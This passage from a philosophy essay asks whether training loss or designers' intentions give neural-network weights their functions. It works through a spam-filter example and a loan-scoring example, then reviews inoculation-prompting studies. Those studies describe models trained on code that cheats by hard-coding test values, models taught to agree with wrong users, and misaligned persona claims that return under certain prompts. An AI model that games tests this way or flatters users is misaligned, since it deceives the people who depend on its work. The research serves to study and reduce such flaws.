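The hinge loss, by contrast, is still for keeping errors rare, and it fails to do so on these messages. An engineer wouldn't find a broken weight in this filter.

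On Millikan's theory of derived functions, a weight could have two conflicting functions, one from the run's corrections and one from the makers. The makers run the training to get weights that keep errors rare, so the weight plausibly inherits the function of keeping errors rare, just as a chameleon's skin is still supposed to match the ground after turning the wrong brown.

### Where the comparison with natural selection weakens

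Goldstein and Levinstein note that natural selection works on random mutations, while training moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. They set this difference aside because both processes create a clear sense of a goal, and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. With a flawed loss, however, we still have to choose between two goals, because the process leads toward a low hinge loss, while the makers started it to get few errors.

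Training also differs from natural selection in that it changes a single system, not how common a trait is in a population. Butlin acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect. Like the meta-gradient that produced Disco57, gradient descent provides neither the losing rivals that Garson's theory requires nor the copies that Millikan's direct functions require. The view that weights get functions from training therefore depends on Shea's looser condition that a feature became stable because of its effects.

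A feature can also persist without having any effects. Suppose a filter has a weight for the word "zeppelin", which no training message contains. The slope for that weight is always zero, so it keeps its random starting value. It survives training but has no function on any of these accounts, so we can't assume that every weight in a trained network has a function.

Butlin has a further reason for confidence that learning can establish standards. In all real cases, learning is itself a product of natural selection or design, so forms of learning have functions of their own. This gives less support to the view that the loss alone fixes the standard. The makers designed the training to produce a good filter, so if the function of the training supports any standard for the filter's weights, it is that the filter should make few errors.

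### The designers' purposes as a rival source

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) consider where the purposes of an AI system's states might come from. Their invented example is SmartCredit, a network that scores loan applicants from 1 to 1,000. Its programmers trained it on millions of old cases to match the scores human assessors had given. Cappelen and Dever ask what makes an internal state of such a system count as judging that an applicant is a high risk, and explore the idea that this depends on what the state is supposed to do.

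They list three possible sources for this "supposed to". The simplest is the designers' intentions. The second is whatever promotes the system's own survival, or the closest thing an AI system has to survival. The third is the goal of the people and the AI system taken together. They suggest choosing the source that would give human interpreters the most knowledge, but they don't defend any of the three.

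The choice makes a difference when the training signal is flawed. Suppose the old assessors gave low scores to applicants from one district who repaid their loans as reliably as anyone else. Training would then favor weights that lower the scores of people from that district. Those weights do what they are for if we judge them by the loss, but they are defective if we judge them by the intentions of designers who wanted to measure the risk of default. If the bank keeps using SmartCredit because its scores agree with those of the bank's staff, the weights even help keep the system in use.

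The corrections the network received in training predict how it will score the next applicant from that district better than the designers' intentions do. But the designers' intentions explain why somebody should fix the network. A bank that considered only the corrections would have no reason to call the low scores a fault.

### Side effects and overly narrow functions

Even if training gives parts their functions, we still have to decide which of their effects count as functions. Elber-Dorozko discusses a similar problem in brain research in *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience*. Neuroscientists often train a network on a task and compare its activity with a brain's. In one well-known case, an object-recognition network predicted 48.5% of the variance in neurons' responses in a visual area of the monkey brain. Researchers often explain such matches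 by saying that training optimized the network for the same task that evolution optimized the brain for.

Elber-Dorozko replies that many abilities don't come from an optimizing process of their own. For example, a scientist who has never seen a lightbulb might notice that it gives off heat and build a radiator as a model of it. The radiator heats just as well, but the scientist has missed that the bulb's heat comes from a mechanism people designed to produce light.

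A flawed loss can cause bad behavior without making that behavior the function of any part of the model. Training lowered the spam filter's weight because of the tenth message, despite the effect on the nine ordinary-looking spam messages, so sending those nine to the inbox is a side effect. Because the filter does this reliably, someone studying it could make the same mistake and conclude that the weight is for letting them through.

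A description of a part's function can also be too narrow. If a scientist trains a network only to tell zebras from tigers, it may learn to call anything black and white a zebra. People also have to tell zebras from chessboards and crosswalks, so they are unlikely to identify zebras that way. A part of the network that looks like a zebra detector may therefore be for detecting black and white.

Correlations can also mislead. Elber-Dorozko describes a study in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a microprocessor running three video games. They found a "Donkey Kong transistor", although nobody designs chips with transistors for particular games. Elber-Dorozko treats history mainly as evidence about how a system works, and one can accept the argument without thinking that history defines what a system computes. A trained network's history includes more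 than the loss, as recent experiments with instructions show.

### The same flawed answers with different instructions

If the loss alone determined what a network learns, training on the same flawed answers with the same loss should give the same result. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested a way to keep language models from learning the flaw in such answers. They left the answers unchanged but added to each training prompt an instruction asking for the flaw, then removed the instruction at test time.

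In their main experiment, they trained Qwen-2-7B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, on Python problems. Every training answer cheated by hard-coding the expected value for the one test in the prompt. Without added instructions, the model learned to cheat. When it was trained with an added instruction, such as to write code that works only on the provided test and fails on other inputs, it cheated less and solved more problems correctly. The team counted a solution as correct only if it also passed two hidden tests, and averaged the results over five training runs. With two of the four instructions, the model did better than before training, even though it had been trained only on cheating answers.

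Instructions that had nothing to do with cheating worked much worse, so a mere difference between the training and test prompts doesn't explain the result. Nor did it help much to leave the training prompts alone and ask for a general solution at test time. The team found similar benefits in three other settings:

- Restaurant reviews in which a mention of ambiance always went with a high rating.
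- Math questions in which the user was always right, which taught the model to agree with users.
- Persuasive but toxic replies from Reddit.

The method is sensitive to wording. In the math experiment, one instruction told the model to behave as though the user had the right answer. Changing "behave" to "respond" removed much of its effect. Most of the instructions that asked for the flaw and reduced agreement with wrong users also slightly lowered accuracy on the original math task.

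Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, ran a simpler test of the effect. They trained GPT-4.1 on correct answers to short math problems, rewritten in particular languages and styles, and then asked it general questions without the added instruction.

| Training answers | Added instruction | Answers to new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish, in capitals | None | Spanish, in capitals |
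| Spanish, in capitals | "You always speak in Spanish." | English, often in capitals |
| Spanish, in capitals | "You always capitalize your responses." | Spanish, almost never in capitals |
| Half Spanish, half French | None | About 60% Spanish, 40% French |
| Half Spanish, half French | Speak Spanish, on the Spanish half only | French |

Their explanation is that an instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behavior. The slope of cross-entropy makes this plausible. Suppose the model gives a Spanish reply a probability of 0.01 when no instruction asks for Spanish. The slope is then −0.99, as it was for the badly misjudged spam message earlier. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.95, the slope is only −0.05, so the push toward Spanish is about twenty times weaker.

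Tan and colleagues tested this explanation by first teaching a model to associate a name with a trait, such as "Alice" with capital letters. An instruction that relied on the association worked only after the model had learned it. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions which brought out more of the flaw before training tended to suppress it better afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four cases. But in their main experiment with Qwen, none of the instructions brought out any cheating before training, and they still worked. The model may have learned to follow the instructions during training, but this case doesn't fit the simplest version of the explanation.

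A similar change would fix the ten-message spam filter. Its makers could add a second input, a flag that is 1 for the tenth message and 0 for all others, with weight v. Setting w = 1 and v = 21 then gives every message a margin of exactly 1, so the hinge loss is zero. When the flag is 0, the filter again recognizes ordinary-looking spam. The loss formula and labels haven't changed, but training can now correct for the outlier through v instead of making w negative. The filter has to learn the flag's effect in training, whereas a language model can usually follow the instruction already.

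The instruction does change the loss, as a defender of the original claim could point out, because cross-entropy scores each answer given the prompt. But "the loss" then includes the formula, the answers and the prompts, and the results still depend on what the model knew at the start. The claim becomes that most of the training recipe determines what the network learns, which few people would dispute.

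### What the instructions leave in place

Later work suggests that the flawed behavior remains available in the trained model. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studied models whose training data led them to claim to be Adolf Hitler. When trained with one inoculating instruction, none made the claim when tested without a prompt, but giving the same instruction at test time brought it back in 90% of cases. In models trained with a different instruction, misaligned answers fell only from 11% to 6%. Some harmless-looking prompts raised that rate significantly, including one that told the model to act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

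*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that brought a behavior back most strongly put the model into internal states close to those it had during the inoculated training. That similarity predicted the behavior's return better than similarity of wording or meaning did. The evidence is correlational, so it doesn't establish that the internal similarity causes the return, and it comes from two behaviors in Qwen2.5 models of two sizes.

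Wichers and colleagues tested only supervised training. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) compared inoculating instructions in reinforcement learning with a method that trains the model on special texts. In a test with two training tasks, the inoculating instructions worked better than the texts, both when the evaluation questions came without extra instructions and when every question came with a set of them. Those extra instructions increased misalignment most in models without any inoculation. But misalignment varied greatly between runs that differed only in their random seed, so the averages are less informative than usual.

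On the etiological theory, these results suggest that inoculation changes the conditions attached to a part's function. If training stabilized a group of weights because they produced cheating code when someone asked for it, then their function is to produce such code on request. When a harmless prompt activates the same weights, the case is more like a frog snapping at a small black pellet. The frog's response became stable because small black things were usually flies, and it fails when it catches something else.
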